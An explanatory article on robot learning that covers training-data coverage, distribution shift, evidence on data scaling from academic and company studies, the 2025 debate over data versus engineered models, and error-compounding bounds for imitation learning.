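# Training data coverage, evaluation and trust in robots that learn

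## Robot learning, training coverage and distribution shift

In robot learning, engineers obtain a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming each movement. For most robots since the factory arm Unimate appeared more than sixty years ago, engineers have described the arm, the objects and the contacts between them in equations, and computed motions from those. The equations are hard to get right when a robot has to handle unfamiliar things in untidy places. To avoid this difficulty, engineers can record somebody performing the task and use a training procedure to fit a program to the recording.

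Roboticists call the fitted program a policy. At each moment it takes sensor readings, usually camera images and the angles of the robot's joints, often with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the next movement. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a policy by this function alone, regardless of its internal structure. A policy may be a chain of separate modules for deciding, planning and control, or a single neural network that turns pixels into motor commands.

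### Demonstrations and where they come from

A demonstration is a recording of a task being done, stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action that went with it. *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person moves a small "leader" arm by hand while a second arm copies it. The recording holds the camera frames, the positions of the second arm's six joints, and the leader's positions, which serve as the actions to imitate.

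Steering a real robot in this way is called teleoperation. Operators also use virtual-reality controllers or guide the arm through the motion by hand. The resulting actions run directly on the robot that produced them, but every hour of data requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) orders the alternatives by how much of this direct usability they give up for scale.

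Data from handheld grippers comes closest to teleoperation data. A person does the task with the gripper in an ordinary home, without a robot present. The device records the gripper's path but not joint angles, so an engineer must later convert the path into motions that a particular arm can make. Video of people using their own hands is even more plentiful and also shows real physics, but it contains no robot actions, so software has to reconstruct them from the images. Simulators generate robot actions in parallel at almost no extra cost, with exact labels for contact and success, but they only approximate real physics.

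The datasets are large by the standards of robotics. DROID, which operators recorded with virtual-reality controllers, holds 76,000 demonstrations, or about 350 hours, and Open X-Embodiment pools 2.4 million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. But the way data is collected can create a mismatch between training and use. When an operator steers the arm by a handle on the arm itself, the operator's hand can appear in the training images but is absent once the robot works alone. Ye and colleagues also list failures and recoveries among the things datasets still lack. Operators mostly record tasks going well, so a policy has few examples of what to do after a slip.

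### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning uses recorded demonstrations to train a policy *f* that predicts the demonstrator's action *a* from an observation *o*. Training adjusts *f* to minimise the average of a penalty *L*(*a*, *f*(*o*)) over all the recorded pairs of observation and action. The penalty grows with the gap between the recorded action and the predicted one. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as the most widely used approach in robot learning.

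The main alternative to behaviour cloning is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. On real hardware, this trial and error is slow and can be dangerous, and a badly designed reward can teach the robot the wrong thing. Behaviour cloning needs neither a reward nor trial and error, but Capuano and colleagues note that a cloned policy can at best match its demonstrator.

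A second difficulty is that people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach for a cup from the left and half from the right, a policy that outputs a single best guess will tend to average them and head for the middle, where no demonstrator went. Newer policies therefore learn a distribution over sequences of actions and draw one sequence from it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives Diffusion Policy as an example. The robot carries out only the first few moves of each predicted sequence, then takes new images and predicts again.

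The fresh images help the robot correct itself, but its own small errors can still lead it into situations the demonstrators rarely encountered.

### What VLAs and world-action models add

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a network that has already learned to relate pictures to words, and continues its training on robot data. RT-2, an early VLA, output its actions in the same form as text. Later systems such as OpenVLA and π0 used much larger and more varied robot datasets. The pretraining on pictures and words helps a VLA recognise objects and follow instructions. For example, it can connect "the chipped mug" to the right object without a demonstration for that phrase, but this does not give it the skill to handle the object. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot that recognises a new cup does not necessarily know how to grip it.

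Zhang and colleagues define a world model as one that predicts what will happen next given an action. It does not control a robot by itself. A world-action model is a policy that ties its choice of actions to a forecast of future images. In their example of clearing a table, a VLA outputs the arm movements that should put a dish in the sink. A world-action model may first generate a short video of the dish arriving there, and a separate module then works out which movements would produce that video. Other designs generate the video and the movements together, or skip the finished video and use the internal features of the video network. Skipping the finished video saves computing time but leaves engineers less to inspect.

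Models that forecast video and then convert it into robot movement are appealing partly because video is far more plentiful than teleoperation data. Video lacks robot actions, but it can still train the forecasting part of the model. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) covers GR-1, a system that learned to predict video from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person footage, before it learned robot actions. A drawback is that the module that converts video into movement will follow a forecast even when it is wrong.

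### Coverage and representativeness

All of these methods depend on what the data contain, and "good data" can mean two things. Coverage is the range of scenes, objects, motions and robot states in a dataset. Representativeness is how well its mix of situations matches the mix the robot will meet in use.

Suppose a company wants a robot to clear cups in a particular flat and has 10,000 demonstrations. Their coverage is excellent, with ceramic mugs, wine glasses, steel tumblers, paper cups and a toddler's beaker on shelves, in sinks and on crowded counters, but 9,000 show a white mug on a clear table and only 20 show a glass among dirty plates. Glasses among dirty plates might make up a fifth of the work in the flat, but they appear in only one recording in 500. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over the recordings, so those 20 have little effect, and training can produce a policy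 that handles white mugs well and glasses badly. Some skill with mugs will probably carry over to glasses, but researchers disagree about how much.

Training data can also have the right mix but miss rare cases. A month of recordings in that same flat would have the right mix but might contain no wine glasses, because the owner takes them out twice a year. On those two evenings, the robot would have no similar example to copy.

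A missing case requires new recordings, but a poor mix can sometimes be fixed by reweighting the existing ones. Whether a dataset is representative depends on where the robot will be used, so the 10,000 cup demonstrations may suit a showroom well. Ye and colleagues describe diversity across tasks, objects, scenes, viewpoints, instructions, robot bodies, behaviours and outcomes. A dataset can be broad along most of these and narrow along one. Ye and colleagues add that more data brings limited benefit when the recordings repeat each other or when the collection conditions are systematically biased.

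### Distribution shift

Machine learning methods generally assume that the data a system trains on and the data it later faces come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases with the same frequencies. Distribution shift occurs when the two distributions differ. A situation unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) separates visual differences in the surroundings from structural ones. It also covers the "reality gap", the drop in performance that robots often show when they move from a simulator to the physical world.

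The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and four other universities, alters LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, in 42 ways that keep each task possible and its goal the same. Of these changes, 22 are static shifts, which are made before the robot moves and last for the whole attempt. The other 20 are runtime shifts, which happen during the attempt, for instance as the gripper closes or while it carries the object. The table gives examples.

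| What changes | Static: set before the attempt | Runtime: arises during it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | An object in a new colour; a new table texture | The lighting changes partway, then returns |
| Wording | A paraphrase of the instruction | A restatement of the instruction mid-task |
| Object position | The target in a new place, or two objects swapped | The target moves as the gripper approaches |
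| Robot state | A different starting pose, or a calibration error | A sudden displacement of the joints |
| Camera | A camera at a new angle | A camera feed that cuts out |
| Events in the task | (none) | A first grasp that fails; an object that drops on the way |

A static shift tests whether the policy's training carries over to new conditions. A runtime shift tests whether the robot can use new sensor readings to adjust its actions. A policy may do well at one and badly at the other, though all 17 policies in the benchmark had lower success rates under both. Performance can also differ across the kinds of shift in the rows. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a VLA called NEO-VLA coped well with changed camera views and reworded instructions but struggled when objects were in unfamiliar arrangements or the goal of the action was new. A buyer therefore learns little from the claim "robust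 to distribution shift" without knowing which kind of shift it refers to.

The benchmark's list of 42 still omits changes in mass, friction and stiffness, and the simulator places dropped objects within reach instead of letting them fall. A robot in a kitchen would soon have to handle full cups, which are heavier than empty ones, and wet cups, which slip.

### Why errors cost more in a body

A robot's own actions can also change the conditions it faces. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it away. Suppose the gripper closes without catching the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable, or the movement late, and the camera image alone may not show which. The attempt may also have knocked the cup over, so that the next images show a scene the original plan did not allow for. A text model also builds on its own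 earlier output, but a reader can delete a bad paragraph and ask again. A robot's mistake may be impossible to undo, as when it breaks a glass, or may leave it in a situation where its original plan no longer works.

Whether a robot can safely stop depends on the task and the moment. A robot that stops while balancing, or while holding a load over someone's foot, may do more damage than one that continues to a place where it can safely set things down.

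*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), by researchers at SparkLab and four universities, defines trustworthy embodied intelligence as "sustained safe success". "Embodied" means that the system acts through a physical body. To meet the definition, a system must reliably complete its intended tasks while the risks stay within acceptable bounds, and it must continue to do so as its surroundings and the system itself vary.

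Task completion alone falls short of this in several ways. A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task, so putting a cup in the cupboard counts as a success even if the arm strikes a child's hand on the way. A high average can also hide a rare and severe failure. One good afternoon in the laboratory does not satisfy the word "sustained", because new software, worn parts or a wider range of tasks can each invalidate earlier results. The criterion for success may also be too weak. For example, a robot might be counted as having washed a cup because it went through every motion of washing, even though the cup is still dirty.

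A robot must also be capable to meet the definition, since one that refuses every request is safe but useless. The SparkLab group sets no universal threshold for acceptable risk. They hold that a claim of trustworthiness applies only to a stated robot, task, setting and body of evidence, and they grade the strength of these claims in levels.

### Five views of what reliability needs

Roboticists disagree about how to reach that standard. At the 2025 International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta, six of them held a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the community as divided. Goldberg (2025) made the case for engineering in the title of an editorial published alongside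 the debate, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*.

Five views recur in the wider literature. Supporters of broad data expect that demonstrations from enough homes, objects and robots will leave few situations unfamiliar. Advocates of models and physical structure argue that engineers already know much about geometry, contact and planning, and that robots should not have to relearn it from recordings. Those who put testing first argue that developers cannot tell which policies are reliable until trials vary the conditions and report the failures. A fourth group assumes that any learned policy will sometimes err, and wants separate safeguards, with proofs where possible, to limit what it can do. A fifth group wants safety and human values to be part of the policy's own training, because an outside check cannot catch every action that is physically possible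 but unacceptable.

Most researchers combine several of these approaches. Capuano and colleagues back learning but say six decades of classical robotics are too valuable to discard. The SparkLab group wants to combine capable models, hardware safeguards, evidence and monitoring. Researchers disagree mainly about which approaches to work on first and which a robot could do without.

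## The case that broad data makes robots reliable

At the Atlanta debate, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. According to MIT CSAIL's account, Rus began with the limits of physical models, whose "assumptions collapse" outside controlled settings. No first-principles model captures folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. Rus called model-based solutions powerful and elegant for the tasks they fit, but argued that a robot needs experience for the rest.

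Rus's laboratory collects some of that experience in a test kitchen. Volunteers wear sensors that record their joint and muscle movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. The researchers aim to capture rare but important events that a programmer working from models would miss.

Tedrake argued that robots become more robust as their training data grows, as language and vision models did. A two-armed robot with simple grippers had learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip and cuts to each apple's size, firmness and shape. Engineers used to program a robot's recovery from mistakes by hand, but as Tedrake's team added demonstrations across more tasks, recovery began to appear without that programming. Tedrake still expects robots to need both data and models, and considers it unsettled which should lead.

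Companies that build robot models make a similar case. NVIDIA (2026) describes human data as "the most scalable source of robot intelligence" and built its humanoid model GR00T N1.7 on that premise. Physical Intelligence trained its VLA π0.5 on a mixture of sources so that the robot would learn both how to perform a skill and when it is appropriate, such as which objects to put away when cleaning a kitchen. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) makes the boldest statement, in a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

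The companies also believe the improvement is predictable. A developer that knows roughly how much better a robot will get with ten times the data can budget for reliability.

### How a power law works

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance. The usual form is a power law, *Y* = *βX*^*α*, where *X* is the amount of data, *Y* is the remaining error and *α* is negative. Each doubling of the data then removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

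Suppose a robot fails 40% of the time after training in 10 kitchens, and each doubling of the number of kitchens cuts its failure rate by a quarter. It will fail 30% of the time after 20 kitchens, 22.5% after 40 and about 17% after 80. The last doubling takes 40 new kitchens and lowers the failure rate by less than six percentage points. The robot keeps improving, but each further point takes more new kitchens than the one before.

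### Varying rooms, objects and repetitions

Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes looked for such a law in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, trained versions of Diffusion Policy on them, and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real arm. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drink bottle, tips it into a mug and sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

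For each task, the researchers built one dataset with 32 objects in one environment, one with a single object in 32 environments, and one with 32 environments that each had a different object. They aimed for 120 demonstrations per object, environment or pair. From each dataset they trained 21 policies, varying the number of objects, environments or pairs (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32) and the share of demonstrations used. They tested the policies only on objects or environments absent from training. Testers graded each step of a rollout from 0 to 3, and the researchers shuffled the policies so that testers did not know which one was running.

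Scores rose with the number of environments and objects, roughly as a power law. The table gives the results for the mouse task when both the environment and the object were new. The shortfall is the distance from a perfect score of 1. The last column comes from fitting a power law to the six measured values.

| Environment-object pairs in training | Measured shortfall | Shortfall on the fitted line |
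|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On the fitted line, each doubling of the pairs cuts the shortfall by about 38%. The researchers forecast from this fit that the robot would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99, but left it to others to test this. That is 37 times as many pairs as in the largest dataset they tried. The fit is also loose, since at one pair it gives a shortfall greater than 1, which is impossible. Some error may remain however much data the robot has, and the researchers say that six data points are too few to estimate how much.

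There is firmer evidence that extra demonstrations with the same pair of environment and object help only up to about 50 per pair. Two of the mouse policies each learned from about 450 demonstrations. The one trained on four pairs scored 0.39, and the one trained on 32 pairs scored 0.85. The same comparison for the bottle task gave 0.59 and 0.77. In a further experiment with 16 environments and four objects in each, scores levelled off at around 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400. They therefore advise collectors to visit as many environments as possible, use one object in each, and move on after 50 demonstrations.

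The researchers then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. Average success rates in eight unfamiliar environments were 87.5% for the towel, 90% for the charger, and 85% and 92.5% for the two original tasks. But in one of those environments the robot succeeded at the bottle task only 40% of the time, and the testers kept the bottle's cap on, so the robot never had to pour any water. Each policy can perform only one task. At least one simulation experiment has since produced evidence against the value of varied environments.

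### EgoScale and the worth of prediction error

In the Tsinghua result, a policy learns one task from scratch. The companies want to train one large model on a broad range of data first (pretraining), so that it can then learn each new task with a short stage of further training (fine-tuning).

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), mostly at NVIDIA, measured the effect of the amount of pretraining. Their data was first-person video of people using their hands in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the motion of each wrist and finger and converted it into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The group pretrained versions of a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of this video. They then fine-tuned each on recordings of a humanoid robot doing five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving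 liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 robot demonstrations, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

They measured prediction error, the average squared gap between the hand movements the model predicts and those a person made, on 2,000 human recordings kept out of training. The error fell almost exactly in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of video, following *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*, where *L* is the error and *D* the hours. The formula makes sense only if *D* is in thousands of hours, because otherwise the squared error, which cannot be negative, would fall below zero beyond about 3,000 hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

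Here each doubling of the data subtracts a fixed amount, about 0.002, whereas a power law would remove a fixed fraction. The line would reach zero at roughly three million hours, so it has to flatten before that point. Zheng and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested and do not extrapolate beyond it.

A sceptic can object that falling prediction error need not produce a working robot. The error is measured only in situations that a person reached, and a robot's own mistakes can take it outside them. The robot could drop as many bottles as before even if its model predicts a person's actions more accurately.

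EgoScale provides the most direct evidence, because the group also tested every version on the robot. Average task completion rose at every step as prediction error fell, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000. Task completion is scored from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress.

The 2024 Tsinghua study helps show how far this agreement extends. When the researchers added environment-object pairs to the bottle task, prediction error tracked the testers' scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98. When they varied objects alone, the correlation weakened to −0.73. They also compared two training methods. Adjusting only a small part of the pretrained vision network, which takes less compute than full retraining, gave a lower error (0.0049 against 0.006) but a worse robot (a score of 0.72 against 0.90). The researchers concluded that prediction error is useful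 mainly for spotting policies with obvious faults. It thus seems a fair guide to whether more data is helping one model trained one way, but not to which training method is better.

Zheng and colleagues' robot results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Their evaluators laid an image of the intended starting scene over the camera view, so every attempt began in nearly the same way. The scores show that human video helps a robot learn a hard task from few robot demonstrations, but not how the robot would do in a different room.

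For their full training recipe, the group also collected about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot doing similar tabletop tasks, with matching cameras. They left this matched data out of the scaling experiment. When trained on both the matched data and the large-scale video, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts after a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones. Versions that lacked either dataset failed. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) therefore concludes only that human data can drive this kind of learning given a small, carefully aligned bridging dataset and a robot hand that moves much like a human one.

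### A hundred tasks in unfamiliar scenes

A harder test is to let a robot attempt tasks in new surroundings without fine-tuning. The AgiBot Research Team did this in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) with a world-action model of the same name. The team pretrained the model's two main parts separately, the image planner on 39,000 hours of video and the movement module on 32,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained them together on 300, 1,200, 5,000 or 30,000 hours.

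They tested the resulting models on 100 short tasks, such as closing a drawer, stirring coffee and passing an object from hand to hand, with ten attempts at each. None of the scenes, backgrounds, lighting or individual objects appeared in the training data. On the team's main robot, the overall success rate was 17.1% at 300 hours, 22.6% at 1,200, 27.3% at 5,000 and 44.1% at 30,000. The number of tasks at which the robot succeeded at least once rose from 39 to 76.

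The parts of the 300-hour model had already been trained on tens of thousands of hours of data, so the curve shows only the effect of the joint stage. The larger models could also train for longer, and the team calls the experiment a practical comparison that does not separate the effect of data volume from that of computing power.

A hundredfold increase in joint training data cut failures from 83% of attempts to 56%, or by about 6% for each doubling. Failures fell faster over the last part of that increase, by about 10% per doubling. Even at that rate, the robot would need nearly four billion hours of data to reach 90% success, which suggests that adding more data alone is an impractical way to make robots reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

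Success varied widely by type of skill, and much of the variation followed the amount of training data. The team compared hours of training recordings with success rates across 19 groups of skills and found a strong correlation of 0.80. On the fitted curve, a skill with a 30% success rate would reach about 75% with ten times as many recordings. Zips had only 16.4 hours of recordings, and the robots failed all 240 attempts at them. Success at handing an object from one arm to the other, which had 591 hours, rose from 34% to 70% as the joint training data grew.

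The team did not assign hours to skills at random, so the skills with the most recordings may also be the easier ones. The team's best reply is that some demanding skills became usable with enough data. The robot improved at stacking and handovers, which need precision or coordination between two arms. Wiping and sweeping involve very similar motions, but their success rates differed substantially.

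The team repeated the tests on another of its robots, which had supplied under 2% of the joint training data. That robot also improved, from 13.4% to 31.1%. It reached 20% at flipping objects with only 1.2 hours of its own recordings of that skill, so it probably learned from the other robots' data. This is encouraging for supporters of broad data because recordings from one robot can help fill gaps in another's.

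### What the companies report

Generalist's GEN-0 had by far the largest dataset of its time, at 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company fitted a power law to the prediction error after fine-tuning on 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Its smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data. Generalist also tested the models on real robots in blind comparisons, and those with more pretraining had higher success rates after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best success rates, up to 99% in some cases, needed the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data.

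Generalist agrees with the Tsinghua researchers that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It pretrains models on different suppliers' recordings and tracks which recordings improve the result.

By April 2026, when Generalist released GEN-1, the dataset had passed half a million hours, all of it from people wearing recording devices. That is about 57 years of continuous recording, against the 100,000-year gap in the title of Goldberg's editorial. GEN-1 learned each new task from about an hour of robot data. The company published comparisons for three tasks:

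| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages Generalist advertises (19%, 64% and 99%) match the averages of these three rows. The improvement from the first column of figures to the second is good evidence for broad data, because the two models differ in whether they had any pretraining. The improvement to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data but also reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model on the robot. At 99%, a robot that folds 200 boxes a day would spoil about two, and Generalist says that some jobs would need a higher rate. It also says that other tasks it attempted fell short of 99%.

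Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes the company's newest model. Generalist tested it on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, that the company had not deliberately included in the pretraining data. Given one recorded demonstration as input and no further training, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. After more than eight months of pretraining, the model's prediction error was still falling.

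In the same month, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world-action model trained on a still larger dataset of more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company reports that more pretraining alone, with the task-specific data unchanged, raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. It also says that policies trained on more human video consistently did better across 15 benchmark tasks. Dyna calls its result the first true scaling law in robotics, Generalist says GEN-0 was the first to show that such laws exist, and NVIDIA announced the first for dexterity, although the Tsinghua group had published its own in 2024.

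In all these company tests, the developers chose the tasks and graded the results. Generalist's 99% is for selected tasks after training on them, while the results closest to a test on something new are 44% for GE-Act 2.0 without fine-tuning and 59% for GEN-1.5 with one demonstration. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but broad data has so far produced high reliability only when developers added data for the particular job.

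Generalist's models also offer some support for Tedrake's claim about recovery. When somebody knocked a washer out of position in GEN-1's gripper, the robot might put it down and grasp it again, or bring in its other hand. A GEN-1.5 model learned to put a block in a bowl from five minutes of task data. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the model removed it, though the task data had never shown this. The company gives these as examples and does not report how often such recoveries succeed. It also warns that unplanned behaviour can be a liability, because a robot clearing an obstacle may move something its owner wanted left alone.

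## The case that robots also need models and physical structure

Generalist and Dyna gathered at least hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, and still needed extra data for each job. On the other side of the Atlanta debate, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss institute EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that a robot should not have to learn everything this way. The format sharpened their positions, as Grassmann (2025) recounts in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, because each speaker defended an assigned side for three minutes before moving towards a personal view. In the end, all six respected some mixture of the two approaches.

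The three used "models" to mean descriptions of geometry, forces and how objects respond to a push, usually in equations that an engineer can check. Billard argued that real robot data is rare, simulators are limited, and physical tasks vary endlessly, so collecting more recordings without an underlying structure risks producing a brittle robot. Billard compared a robot to a student, who needs good examples more than additional ones. The Tsinghua finding that scores stop rising after about 50 demonstrations per setting fits that comparison.

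Park objected to the cost of collecting data by hand and of the computing that large models need, when physics and biology already supply principles of motion, force and compliance (how far a joint or fingertip yields under load). He added that a system that copes with more than 99 per cent of situations can still fail catastrophically in the rare remainder, as self-driving cars have. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, and asked how much of each a robot should have. She warned that without models, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't".

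### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg, who moderated the debate, has estimated how scarce robot training data is. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported dataset of teleoperated robot recordings held about one year of material, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. At about one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to get as much data as chatbots have.

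He does not think other sources can fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software struggles to recover precise three-dimensional finger motion from flat images. Simulators work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but they are unreliable for handling objects because of tiny errors in friction and contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

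The estimate assumes a constant pace of collection. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News, in an interview that The Robot Report ran as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that eight hours of teleoperation give "just eight more hours of data". That limit applies to each operator, but companies can hire more operators and buy cheaper equipment. According to It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a reply from a roboticist who used to favour planned, modular methods, a mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, roughly the former price of one arm. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data supplier Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data within a year, which is over 11 years of continuous recording.

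Generalist's dataset grew from about 31 years of recordings to 57 in the five months to April 2026. If it kept doubling every six months, it would pass 100,000 years of recordings in five to six years. But the last doubling would require 50,000 years of recordings in half a year, or more than 400,000 people wearing devices full time.

Goldberg would not count most of those hours, because he requires video paired with a robot's motor commands. EgoScale is evidence against such a strict rule. Its robot improved steadily as the model trained on more video of human hands, though it still needed some robot demonstrations.

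The estimate also counts an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot data and assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots do. Goldberg thinks they need more. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a sentence as a one-dimensional string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words. An object moving in space has six degrees of freedom (three for position and three for orientation), and a hand with fingers has about 20. The number of possible motions grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom, and a learner needs samples throughout the region where it must act. This argument probably overstates the difficulty, because most possible hand motions are useless, just as most strings of words are nonsense. Nobody knows how much data the useful motions require, so the 100,000-year figure is better as an illustration of scale than as a forecast.

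Goldberg expects learned, general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and disagrees only about when. He proposes putting robots to work sooner with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers would build separate modules, based on geometry and physics, for tasks such as planning a path or filtering a sensor signal, so that they can test, repair and replace each one. Learning would handle the parts that engineering does badly. The robots would then record data as they work, which would improve them and help them learn related skills.

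His examples are Waymo's robotaxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data, which Ambi has used to teach stacking, a related skill. That is much more than the one-year dataset, but nearly all of it concerns parcels. At Ambi's average pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, so the plan depends on far larger fleets doing more varied jobs.

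### How small errors compound

A shortage of data would matter less if a policy that rarely errs on its demonstrations also rarely erred at work. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and the cost of being in a bad situation is at most 1 per step. In the situations that appear in the demonstrations, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability *e*. Assume the worst about what follows a mistake: the robot never returns to a familiar situation and pays the full cost at every remaining step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the argument in this form:

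1. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1), because the policy must get *t* − 1 steps right and then slip.
2. A slip at step *t* spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps, including the step itself, at a cost of 1 each.
3. The expected extra cost is the sum of *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1) × (*T* − *t* + 1) over all the steps.
4. The factor (1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1) is never more than 1, so the sum is at most *e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or *eT*(*T* + 1)/2. This is at most *eT*².

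For a 100-step task and a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps, the bound *eT*² is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so the robot could lose up to a tenth of the task on average. (The exact sum in step 3 is 4.9.) If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected cost would be 0.1. At 200 steps the bound rises to 40, and at 1,000 steps it is 1,000, the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

More demonstrations reduce *e*, but the number needed grows quickly with the length of the task. For a task of *T* steps in a world with *S* distinct situations, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a robot cloning a consistent demonstrator from *N* demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator's performance by at most on the order of *ST*²/*N*. A task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. They also proved that no method can improve on this order in the worst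 case, even if the robot can consult the demonstrator while practising.

Their further result gives the clearest mathematical support for using models. If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the situation, a suitable method lowers the cost to at most the order of *ST*^1.5/*N*. For a 100-step task, that is about 10 times lower, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a finite list of situations and perfect knowledge of the physics. An engineer can come close to knowing the physics of a rigid arm in free space, but not of a wet towel.

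### Correction by the demonstrator

In practice the demonstrator can often help a great deal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The engineer trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it run. The demonstrator then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these labelled situations to the dataset, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats the process. The dataset gradually fills with the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

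The benefit depends on *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is then at most about *uTe*, plus a constant, where *e* is now the error rate in the situations that the policies reach during training. Suppose a misplaced gripper takes at most five steps to put right. With the same values of *T* and *e* as before, *uTe* is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, compared with a bound of 10 for plain cloning. Doubling the length of the task only doubles this figure.

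If the gripper has knocked a glass to the floor, even the demonstrator cannot rescue the task. Then *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to *eT*², which reconciles the result with Rajaraman and colleagues' finding that a demonstrator on call does not help in the worst case. A robot must also make mistakes before anybody can correct them. This is harmless in the racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, which Ross and colleagues used as tests, but less so in a kitchen. DAgger allows for this by letting the demonstrator control the robot part of the time in early rounds.

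### When actions are continuous

The *eT*² bound counts each action as right or wrong. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot arm chooses among infinitely many positions and practically never matches the demonstrator exactly, so *e* is 1 for every policy and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measured how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. They proved that for some tasks, the error in use exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

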